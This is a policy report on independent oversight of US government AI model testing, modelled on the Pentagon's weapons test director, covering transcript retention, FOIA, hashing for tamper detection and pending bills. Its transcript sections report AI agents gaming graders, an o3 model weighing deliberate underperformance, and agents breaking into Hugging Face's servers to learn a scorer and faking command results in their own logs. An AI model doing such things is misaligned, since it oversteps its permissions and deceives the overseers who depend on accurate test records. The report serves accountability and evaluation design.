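The Senate backed the new office by 91 votes to 5 in 1983. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross recall two of the scandals behind the vote: M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

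The armed services were testing weapons they had requested, which gave them a reason to be easily satisfied. Members of Congress worried that the tests were inadequate and that Congress was not getting the information it needed to oversee weapons programmes, according to a statement from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025).

Congress let the military services keep running tests but put an independent civilian director over them. The director is therefore more a supervisor of testers than a tester, and an AI equivalent could oversee CAISI and the NSA without replacing either.

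### What the law requires

The president must choose the director "solely on the basis of fitness", with Senate confirmation, according to the text of the law in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The president can dismiss the director at any time but must tell both houses of Congress why, a protection that CAISI's heads don't have.

The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can take a concern straight to the defence secretary without anyone's approval. The director can also send observers to any operational test and see any Defense Department record they consider necessary for the job. Since 2018 this access has explicitly covered data on simulations, including evidence of their accuracy.

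Under another part of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, operational testing of a major weapon cannot begin until the director has approved the plan in writing, including its funding. The director also decides how many copies the department must buy for testing, so if the director wanted twenty missiles, the army could not save money by buying three. The testers of Heron, the imaginary AI model, stopped after three attempts because nobody had the power to require more.

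By law, the manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. A company that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for judging it. The director can hire such a company as an adviser only after finding, in writing, that it will be impartial, and the Defense Department's inspector general reviews each of these exceptions.

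When testing ends, the director writes a report with separate opinions on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Suitability covers practical matters such as reliability. The congressional defence committees must receive the report in "precisely the same form" as the defence secretary, who may attach comments but may not rewrite it. A similar rule for AI would have stopped the official from softening the warning about Heron.

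The department may make a major weapon in small numbers before the tests finish, but it may not make a final decision to go beyond that until the committees have the report. Major systems and munitions also need survivability and lethality tests before full-scale production. None of these rules requires the director's verdict to be favourable, so the department can go ahead even after a damning report.

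The director must also send Congress a summary of the year's operational testing by 31 January. If the summary contains restricted information, the director must send an unrestricted version at the same time. Congress gave this duty an expiry date in 2016, extended it twice, and then removed the date in 2021, so the annual report is now permanent.

### The F-35

The F-35 fighter, America's most expensive weapon, completed six years of combat testing in September 2023. The director's office told the House Armed Services Committee in a written statement that it had approved the test plan in stages, beginning with cold-weather trials. Open-air ranges could not reproduce the dense defences the aircraft might face, so the testers also needed a simulator. In DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*, Raymond O'Toole, then the acting director, called the simulator critical to an adequate test.

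O'Toole signed the final F-35 report in February 2024. All 382 pages were secret, including the introductory letter, according to a Bloomberg story in The Spokesman-Review. Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) reported that a redacted version, released later, described poor reliability, guns that did not shoot straight and unresolved concerns about cyber defences. Some aircraft missed their tests because they were waiting for repairs or spare parts. Others failed after take-off, before the test could start.

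About a month after the report, the Pentagon approved full-rate production. The approval came during a nearly year-long pause in accepting new aircraft, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. It was largely symbolic, because the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, was already building jets at the full rate. O'Toole wrote that his results had informed the decision, but there is no public sign that they changed it.

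Officials may have considered the tests and still approved the aircraft. A government could reasonably accept a fighter with serious faults if it already depended on the aircraft and had no better one. But Congress was badly placed to judge whether that was so. The director's staff briefed a House subcommittee in March, yet the armed services committees had the full report only briefly, according to *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO obtained the redacted version through a FOIA request, and the public first learned its contents in November, eight months after the decision.

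The annual reports were more useful to the public. POGO's *F-35 the Part-Time Fighter Jet* cites one showing that only 30 per cent of the fleet could perform all its missions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report* describes another, published ten months after the approval, that found "no improvement" in meeting deadlines for software to fix known faults and add new abilities. Reporters and voters could therefore see that the problems continued after the approval, even though they had not seen the evidence behind that decision at the time.

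### Fewer details for the public

The annual reports had already become less informative. In December 2021 the trade press reported that the office planned to restrict some of what it published about weapons. Congress responded in 2022 by extending the requirement for an unrestricted version to cover reports containing "controlled unclassified" information, a label for material that is not secret but that officials still restrict. POGO still found the next year's public account of the F-35 "rather thin".

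On 30 July 2026 the current director, Amy Henninger, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. Readers now need a military access card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon explained that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. At her nomination hearing in 2025, Henninger had promised Warren the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

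The Pentagon's worry is plausible for future reports, since AI can make connections that a human reader would miss, but it is a poor reason to withdraw the old ones. Any foreign intelligence service could have downloaded them years ago, and POGO (2026) has put copies on its own website, so removing them mainly inconveniences honest readers.

Closing the reports to the public may also be illegal. The director's statute requires an unrestricted version to go to Congress but doesn't expressly mention the public. However, Greg Williams of POGO says a separate 2011 law requires unclassified reports to Congress to appear online too. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and answer 26 questions by 26 August. The collection was still closed to the public five days after that deadline, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*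 (2026).

### The staff cuts

Hegseth had ordered cuts to the office on 27 May 2025. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), claimed that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

Published estimates of the staff cut range from about half to three-quarters because they start from different counts. A defence official counted 94 people, including military staff, and the order allowed 46, a cut of 51 per cent, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The GAO counted civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30, or by 76 per cent. Only 106 of the 126 had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk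 fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Warren and Norcross put the cut to the office's budget at almost 80 per cent.

The office had regained some of its posts by January 2026, bringing the total to 45, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The team that assesses cyber defences had nine of its original ten posts, but the team for land weapons had only five of its 19.

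The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 the following year. Some of the drop came from programmes finishing testing, merging or ending, rather than from the staff cuts. But the remaining staff told the GAO that they each had more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the order stopped work by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the data.

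These employees warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults. They have an interest in defending their office, though they also know its work best. The GAO agreed that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity but also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. It did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed.

Hegseth has defended his wider overhaul of weapons buying as a way to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". On this view, waiting years for a weapon endangers troops more than getting an imperfect one now. That can be true in a war, but troops still need to be told about the weapon's flaws. Former defence officials accepted that the cuts could speed up deliveries but feared losing an independent check, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms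 Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging".

In December 2025 Congress amended the director's statute. The defence secretary must now request enough money for the office to do its duties, and must fund its contracts with outside research centres. Warren and Norcross say the GAO's findings show that the department is not complying. Congress also asked for a report within 60 days on how the cuts had affected testing. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) says the office had not sent it by May 2026. The office's annual report was due on 31 January but was dated March.

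The statute still gave the office some protection. Hegseth's order targeted "non-statutory" functions, so the office remained, with its legal duties, its Senate-confirmed director and its right to records. All of CAISI's functions are non-statutory, although bills in Congress would change that.

### What would carry over to AI testing

The government buys the weapons it tests, so it can refuse a bad one. Heron's maker, however, plans to sell to the public, and delaying those sales until Congress had a report would require a new law. Congress could more easily forbid federal agencies to buy Heron until the report arrived, though that would not protect other customers. If agencies already relied on Heron by then, they might find it as hard to refuse as the Pentagon found the F-35.

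AI models also change much faster than weapons. The F-35's combat tests lasted six years, but if testers spent even three months testing Heron, its maker might replace it before they reported. A director of AI testing would have to approve a standard plan in advance, including a minimum number of attempts, and send Congress a short report of the results within days.

Weapons testers face a milder version of this problem, because modern weapons depend on software that keeps changing. The F-35 report needed a separate annex on a newer version of the aircraft. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Carroll Quade, then the office's acting head, proposed using data from a weapon's whole life, starting with the manufacturer's own tests. Using the same approach for AI models would save time, but the government would rely more on evidence from the company it was checking.

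The third difference is that an AI developer can decline government testing, while a manufacturer that wants a Pentagon contract has to accept the Pentagon's tests. The director has a right to the Defense Department's records, so an AI equivalent could see everything the government's testers had recorded, but it could see a developer's own records only if the developer had agreed to hand them over. It would also need a right to records from several departments, since CAISI and the NSA belong to different ones.

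| Rule for weapons | Could it apply to AI tests? |
|---|---|
| The Senate confirms the director, and the president must explain a dismissal | Yes |
| The director judges whether the testing was adequate, separately from the result | Yes, and this would expose a test with too few attempts |
| Congress receives the same report as the secretary | Yes, with secret parts going only to cleared members and staff |
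| The manufacturer stays out of the test | Partly, because a developer may have to set up its model, but it need not choose the tasks or score the results |
| The weapon's own budget pays for the tests | Probably not while testing is voluntary, because a fee would give developers a reason to stay away |
| The director sends Congress an annual report with an unrestricted version | Yes, with an explicit duty to publish it |

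A duty to report can also fail to cover the products it was meant for. The Pentagon has a faster route for buying weapons, the "middle tier", and by February 2026 the director's office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on it. The office's staff fear that the services could choose this route to avoid some tests. Similarly, if Congress required reports only on covered frontier models, the NSA's director could narrow the duty by raising the secret threshold. The weapons law partly addresses this problem by letting the testing director designate additional programmes as major ones. The head of AI testing could have the same power over models that score just below the threshold.

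## Test transcripts: what to keep and who may read them

The Pentagon's director of weapons testing can see any department record the office needs. An official with the same role for AI testing would need transcripts above all, because a score shows whether a model passed a test but not how. US law probably requires agencies to keep many of their transcripts, but it gives the public little chance of reading them.

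### What a transcript contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the full record of a test run into three parts. The inputs are the task, the rules, the tools and any standing instructions the model receives before it starts. The execution is a loop, sometimes repeated thousands of times, in which the model reasons in writing, uses a tool such as a web browser, reads the result and chooses its next step. The outputs are the final answer, the grade and the instructions the grader followed.

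The agency should keep the rules the model had to follow and the grader's instructions, because reviewers need them to judge whether the model broke the rules and whether the grade was fair. It should also keep a list of every run, including abandoned ones, and note which safeguards were on and exactly which version of the model it tested. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some providers replace a model without notice and serve the new one from the same address.

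The cost of storage is rarely a good reason to delete transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times and published all the logs, about 2.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text). That is roughly 10 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary phone.

### How a score can mislead

A model can get a high score by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, described searching the centre's old transcripts for cases in which a model had exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the testers had built it. On CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks that also appears in CAISI's reports on Chinese models, some agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting a particular flaw, and the automatic grader passed them. This happened in at least 4.8 per cent of the logs.

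Cheating was much rarer on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where agents found answers online in at least 0.3 per cent of logs. But all four cases involved OpenAI models, three with GPT-5 and one with o3, and CAISI found none among the nine other models it listed. A low average rate of cheating can therefore hide an advantage for one company's models.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict what the model will do elsewhere, so it matters how an agent got its result. An agent that copied a puzzle's solution from a website would have nothing to copy when attacking a new target.

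Faulty tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. On three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues studied, agents encountered an obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, but no one can tell which from the score alone.

Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in a popular test of airline customer service. Nine tasks had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average rate at which 13 models succeeded on all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40 per cent. Removing the tasks was bound to raise the average, because the researchers had begun with tasks that almost every model failed. The mistakes they found by checking the suspect tasks by hand are stronger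 evidence that the test was flawed. Similar mistakes in a hacking test would make a dangerous model look safe.

A grader may also count a refusal as a failure. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. One model did little except apologise and decline in at least 30 per cent of its attempts. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model, refuses in 30 of 100 attempts and succeeds in 14 of the other 70. Its score is 14 per cent, but it succeeds 20 per cent of the time when it tries, and an attacker who got round its refusals would get the higher success rate.

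Some warnings appear only in a model's written reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log from earlier research in which o3 considered giving wrong answers on purpose because a good score might count against it. Two failures with the same score can also carry very different risks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that tests of web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details.

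### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, read the transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts.

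OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. That selection was good for studying the attack but poor for judging how common the behaviour was. After the reviewers noted gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used an unauthorised message board. The two batches contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning. The reviewers also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

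The reviewers could not question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down, or search the company's systems themselves. They estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' message-board activity from the week of the attack. OpenAI also limited the review to seven questions and to events up to 13 July, although agents compromised parts of the company's own systems after that date. The reviewers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that a fuller inquiry into how training had produced the behaviour could take weeks or months.

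The transcripts suggest that the agents broke into a company mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. A short summary might have said that they did it to steal the answers to a test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they looked for a way to fool the scorer. They also believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

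That belief led some agents to tamper with their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent faked the result of a command. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Testers therefore need a second record that the model cannot reach, such as a log of network traffic kept on a separate machine.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The model overlooked a large amount of data in one analysis and described some deceptive behaviour too charitably. Kirgis and colleagues are more optimistic about AI readers, because looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out a long task. METR asked broader questions about more unusual material, which may explain much of the difference.

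OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations of the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR also admitted that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting choices. An inspector general with a legal right to the records would have less need to keep companies willing to cooperate.

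### Are transcripts federal records?

The Federal Records Act covers recorded information that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and that is worth preserving as evidence of its decisions and activities, or for the information it contains. A transcript that supports an official finding about a model fits this description well, whether it is on paper or on a server.

Under the Act, agencies keep records for different periods, following schedules that the National Archives approves. They must treat a record as permanent until a schedule covers it. No schedule written specifically for AI test transcripts is publicly known.

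A general schedule lets agencies delete "intermediary" records, those used only to produce a later record, once they no longer need them. The category excludes records that provide evidence of how officials reached a decision. If the NSA's director decides that Heron is a covered frontier model, the transcripts behind that decision should therefore not count as intermediary. A tester might still treat transcripts as intermediary and keep only the final report. A schedule that named transcripts and set a minimum retention period, perhaps ten years, would remove the doubt.

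Enforcement is weak. If an agency unlawfully destroys records, its head is supposed to tell the national archivist and seek the attorney general's help in recovering them. Members of the public generally cannot sue to recover them. Deliberate destruction can be a crime, although nobody was charged for destroying the CIA's interrogation tapes.

The terms of the testing agreements are private, so outsiders do not know who owns the transcripts. The developer presumably keeps its rights in the model. But the government must preserve its own copy of a federal record whatever the contract says, so a promise to delete everything after the test would not excuse CAISI from the Act.

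A contract could still leave the government without the full transcript. If Heron runs on its developer's computers, CAISI may see only the answers while the company keeps the written reasoning. CAISI cannot preserve a record it never received or release it in response to a FOIA request. The contract would need to require the company to hand over the complete log.

### What a FOIA request could obtain

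Suppose a reporter asks for the transcripts of Heron's tests. Three of FOIA's exemptions matter most.

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, which would include most of what the NSA recorded while using its secret benchmark. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The National Security Agency Act of 1959 protects information about the agency's activities even if it is unclassified, so the reporter would probably get nothing from the NSA.

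CAISI leads unclassified tests, so it would rely more on Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Heron's hidden instructions would easily qualify, but the questions CAISI's staff wrote would not, because CAISI did not obtain them from the company. Heron's answers are a harder case, since they came from a private product but only in response to a government test.

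The form of the agreement could settle some of these questions. Federal technology-transfer law lets an agency that does joint research with a company under a "cooperative research and development agreement" withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years, even if government staff produced them. Public descriptions of CAISI's agreements do not show whether this rule applies.

FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected the Navy's use of an exemption for personnel rules to withhold data about stored explosives. If an unclassified transcript contained a working attack and no other exemption applied, CAISI might have to get it classified to keep it from a reporter who requested it, which gives testers a reason to classify too much.

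Nobody is publicly known to have sued for CAISI's test transcripts. An earlier request to NIST sought its AI staff's emails about subjects such as misinformation and bias. Protect Democracy's lawsuit concerns the White House's testing framework and names the Commerce Department's export-control bureau as a defendant, but not CAISI.

The government's response to that lawsuit is still a poor sign for anyone seeking transcripts. On 30 October 2026 it withheld all 30 of the records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the seven-page framework, which it withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice. Exemption 1 applies only to classified material, but an official had called the framework unclassified in August. Officials may have classified some of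 it later, which the rules allow under stricter conditions. The judge can read the document privately to decide whether the exemptions apply.

An agency cannot use any of these exemptions to refuse Congress, because FOIA states that it does not authorize withholding information from Congress. The agency may have other grounds for refusing a committee.

### Four levels of access

Agencies could keep every transcript in a sealed archive and require a recorded reason for opening it. This would let investigators answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. AISI could search about 40,000 old transcripts after its July incident only because it had kept them. An archive of successful attacks would attract thieves, so agencies should encrypt it, keep it offline and require two people from different offices to open it.

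An inspector general and cleared committee staff should be able to read everything in the archive. They could find the successful fourth attempt that Heron's testers left out, or compare the NSA's runs with CAISI's. Developers would worry about their trade secrets, but federal employees who disclose those unlawfully can already go to prison, and committees could write similar penalties into their staff's terms of access. The reviewers should use their own computers, because CIA employees improperly accessed Senate staff's files when the staff worked on the agency's computers.

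Outside researchers could see a redacted sample, because they are more likely than auditors to notice a badly designed task, as Kirgis and colleagues did with the airline test. The main risk is that the test questions leak and developers train their models on them, which would ruin the test. Agencies could reduce this risk by sharing only retired tasks or by letting researchers read current ones in a secure room. Redaction could also hide a mistake that a researcher would have caught, so an inspector general who has seen the full transcript should confirm in writing that the redacted parts would not change the conclusion, much as METR did for its own report.

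Agencies could release short transcript excerpts to the public. CAISI has already published one that shows GPT-5 finding and submitting an answer from a website, which explains the problem better than a percentage does. Because an agency can choose excerpts that make its work look good, it should select some of them at random and publish the total number of runs beside them. It should also replace any dangerous steps with a plain description.

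### How many transcripts a reviewer must read

An inspector can learn a good deal from a fairly small random sample of transcripts. If a share *p* of all transcripts is faulty, the chance that all *n* in the sample are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 2 per cent of transcripts are faulty, a sample of 150 has a 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of including at least one of them.

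| Share of transcripts with a fault | Chance that a sample of 150 includes one | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 per cent, the minimum rate of cheating on CVE-Bench | 99.9 per cent | 61 |
| 2 per cent | 95 per cent | 149 |
| 0.3 per cent, the minimum rate of cheating on Cybench | 36 per cent | 998 |

The calculation assumes that the inspector draws the sample at random from a complete list of runs. It would fail if the agency chose the transcripts, or if it learned which ones had been chosen in time to tidy them, as FBI field offices did with their files. It would also fail if the inspector took all 150 transcripts from one test and the faults were in another.

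The inspector must also recognise the faults. A reader who misses half of them has only a 78 per cent chance of catching at least one in the same sample. If the inspector finds none, the true rate is probably below 2 per cent, but that does not rule out a single disastrous run, such as an attack on a real hospital.

CAISI warns that spot checks may not be enough to find rare faults and recommends AI tools that can search every transcript. Its later post, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, describes a joint paper with AISI on how to build such tools and check their accuracy. An inspector could use one to search the whole archive and also read a random sample by hand to check for anything the tool missed.

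### How to detect later changes

A random sample is of little use if somebody has edited the transcripts first. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can reveal such edits because changing even one comma produces a completely different code. Finding another file with the same code is practically impossible with a modern method such as SHA-256.

When Heron's run ended, the testing computer would calculate the hash and send it at once to the inspector general. Two years later, the inspector general could recalculate the hash from the archived transcript. If the two hashes matched, nobody had changed the file. If they differed, somebody had changed or damaged it, although the hashes would not show who did it or which words changed.

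Someone outside the testing team has to hold the original hashes, or an official could edit a transcript and replace its hash too. The inspector also needs a numbered list of runs, with each run added when it starts, so that a deleted transcript leaves a visible gap. If the computer hashes each message separately, researchers can check the parts of a redacted transcript that they are allowed to read. Adding a random string to each message before hashing it stops anyone from testing guesses about the hidden parts.

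The hashes reveal almost nothing about the contents, so the government could publish them even for classified tests. But a hash can show only that a transcript matches what the computer originally recorded. If Heron had faked the result of a command during the test, as some of OpenAI's agents did, the transcript would contain the fake result and still match its hash.

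## Bills and proposals for reporting and independent review

Congress could pass a law specifying which records government testers must keep, who may read them and what the testers must report. None of the main bills on AI testing had become law by early December 2026, and most of the duties they would impose fall on companies. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, though members can reintroduce them.

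### H.R. 9363: a legal basis for CAISI

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) would give CAISI the legal basis it lacks. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June with support from both parties. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). No vote by the full House is publicly known.

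The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that went before the committee, would keep testing voluntary for developers. The centre could make agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations, covering hacking as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would have 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, whereas Executive Order 14409 relies on a secret threshold.

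The bill would not prevent another halt in publication, because the director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to. A director could cite this clause to justify either choice. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and nothing in the bill limits the secretary's power to dismiss a director for publishing too much.

Under another clause, information that a developer provides to the centre would be exempt from FOIA, and the centre could not publish it without the developer's consent. As with FOIA's existing exemption for confidential business information, it is unclear whether this covers the answers that Heron, the imaginary model, gives to the government's questions. If it does, the company could block publication of even a short excerpt from a transcript. Congress could avoid this problem by stating that the clause does not cover what the testers wrote or observed.

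The commerce secretary would have to report to the House science and Senate commerce committees every year, within 90 days of the president's budget. If the budget arrived on 1 February 2027, the report would be due by 2 May. It would cover the centre's budget, goals and staffing, compare American and foreign AI, and describe emerging capabilities that matter for national security. The secretary would not have to disclose how many models the centre had tested, what it had found in any of them, or whether anyone had changed a finding, so the report could omit Heron entirely.

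The House Science Committee text contains no clause on transcripts, inspectors general or the GAO. General laws on records and audits would still apply. The centre would have to follow NIST's internal review procedures for its publications, as far as the director thought practicable, and those reviews might catch some technical errors.

The committee mostly discussed money. Obernolte proposed amendments to raise the bill's funding from $20 million a year to $100 million and to lift its limit of 15 experts hired on special terms, but withdrew both. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum, FedScoop reported. The law would expire after five years, so Congress would at least have to look at the centre again before renewing it.

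### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, deals mainly with companies. It would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, to hire private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifiers would judge whether the developers were controlling catastrophic risks.

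The bill would hold verifiers to standards that it does not apply to government testers. At least every six months, a verifier would report to the department and the developer at the same time. The report would describe the verifier's methods, the material it had reviewed and any limits on its access. A verifier could lose its licence if it approved Heron after three failed attempts and Heron later proved dangerous, but if CAISI made the same mistake, the bill would not require it to tell anyone how many attempts it had made.

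The bill would require developers and verifiers to keep their reports and supporting material for five years. The clause that sets fines for developers omits this duty, perhaps by accident. The bill does not require the government to keep its own transcripts.

The bill leaves a similar gap in incident reporting. If a model escaped control during a CAISI test, its developer would have 72 hours from learning of the escape to report it to the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of. The bill would not require CAISI to report the escape to anyone.

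The FRONTIER Act would require the commerce secretary to notify Congress after restricting a model by emergency order. The secretary could issue such an order against a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Within three days, the secretary would have to send the order and the reasons for it to the Senate commerce committee, the House energy and commerce committee and both judiciary committees. The notice would have to be unclassified as far as practicable, but could include a classified annex. The secretary would also report on the use of these powers every six months.

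If these rules had applied to the restriction on Anthropic's models, which began on Friday 12 June, the committees would have received Commerce's preliminary reasons by Monday 15 June. The first order would have been provisional, lasting up to 45 days, and courts could ordinarily have reviewed it only after the secretary issued a final order. The department would have published any final order or decision to lift an order, with sensitive details removed, but not the provisional order.

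Test results could also reach Congress this way. A final order would need a technical assessment only if the secretary had published methods for judging the danger. The assessment would have to use those methods, and the committees would receive it. Provisional orders would not need an assessment.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could try to avoid the procedure by giving another reason for the restriction, such as foreign spying. The rule would also do little about an informal deal like the one that reportedly delayed GPT-5.6, since only the company could sue.

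The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. That month ten representatives from both parties urged House leaders to act. They objected to relying on companies' "self-selected public reporting of incidents," an objection that applies equally to government testers. The House then left for its election recess a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

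The bill's other main sponsor, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's account that the new version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one, require more incident reports, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns government testers.

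### Other bills in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer draft in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would write CAISI into law and have it evaluate American and foreign systems and analyse the private verifiers' reports. FedScoop reported that the draft would give the centre $100 million a year for three years. The GAO would study obstacles to the government's use of AI, but no section is devoted to reviewing CAISI's tests.

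The draft would also extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 until 2035, according to Mondaq (2026). The extension would presumably preserve the joint reports by seven inspectors general, which do not currently cover AI tests.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft's sponsors are not known to have introduced it in full, but many of its rules for companies reappeared in the FRONTIER Act.

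The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill, would give a government tester far more power. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers of advanced systems would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request. A company that released a system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to CongressDocket, a site that summarises bills.

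The programme would include classified testing. The department would also send Congress a yearly recommendation on how the federal government should oversee advanced AI, but the recommendation need not include any test results. The department's inspector general could examine the programme under existing law.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objects that the bill would in effect create a regulator and provides no new money. The objection about regulation is fair, because a company could not sell its system without cooperating. The lack of money may matter more for oversight, because an underfunded testing programme could easily neglect its transcripts and reports. A June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no action after the bill went to the Senate commerce committee, and no later action is publicly known. A broader Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican,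 includes a programme of the same name.

In October 2026 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a bill that would require AI companies with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more to report security incidents and model problems to the department. They would have 72 hours to report thefts of model weights and similar incidents, and seven days to report serious flaws or worrying behaviour. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The reported terms do not require the Pentagon to tell Congress what it learns. No committee action on the bill is publicly known.

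Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so the bill is a good place to add a reporting requirement. The fiscal 2027 defence and intelligence authorisation bills contain no publicly known clause requiring reports on AI model tests, and neither bill is known to have become law. According to Lau and colleagues, congressional leaders were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, and the talks on AI concerned chip exports to China. Field (2026) found in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that one chamber's version of the defence bill would end roughly 40 existing reporting requirements.

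| Bill | Who tests | Who must learn what, and when | Public version | Classified annex | Inspector general or GAO | Record-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Two committees get a yearly report, which need not include test results | Optional | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Four committees get emergency orders within three days | Final orders and companies' redacted reports | Optional, in notices of orders | GAO, but only on the market for verifiers | Companies and verifiers, five years |
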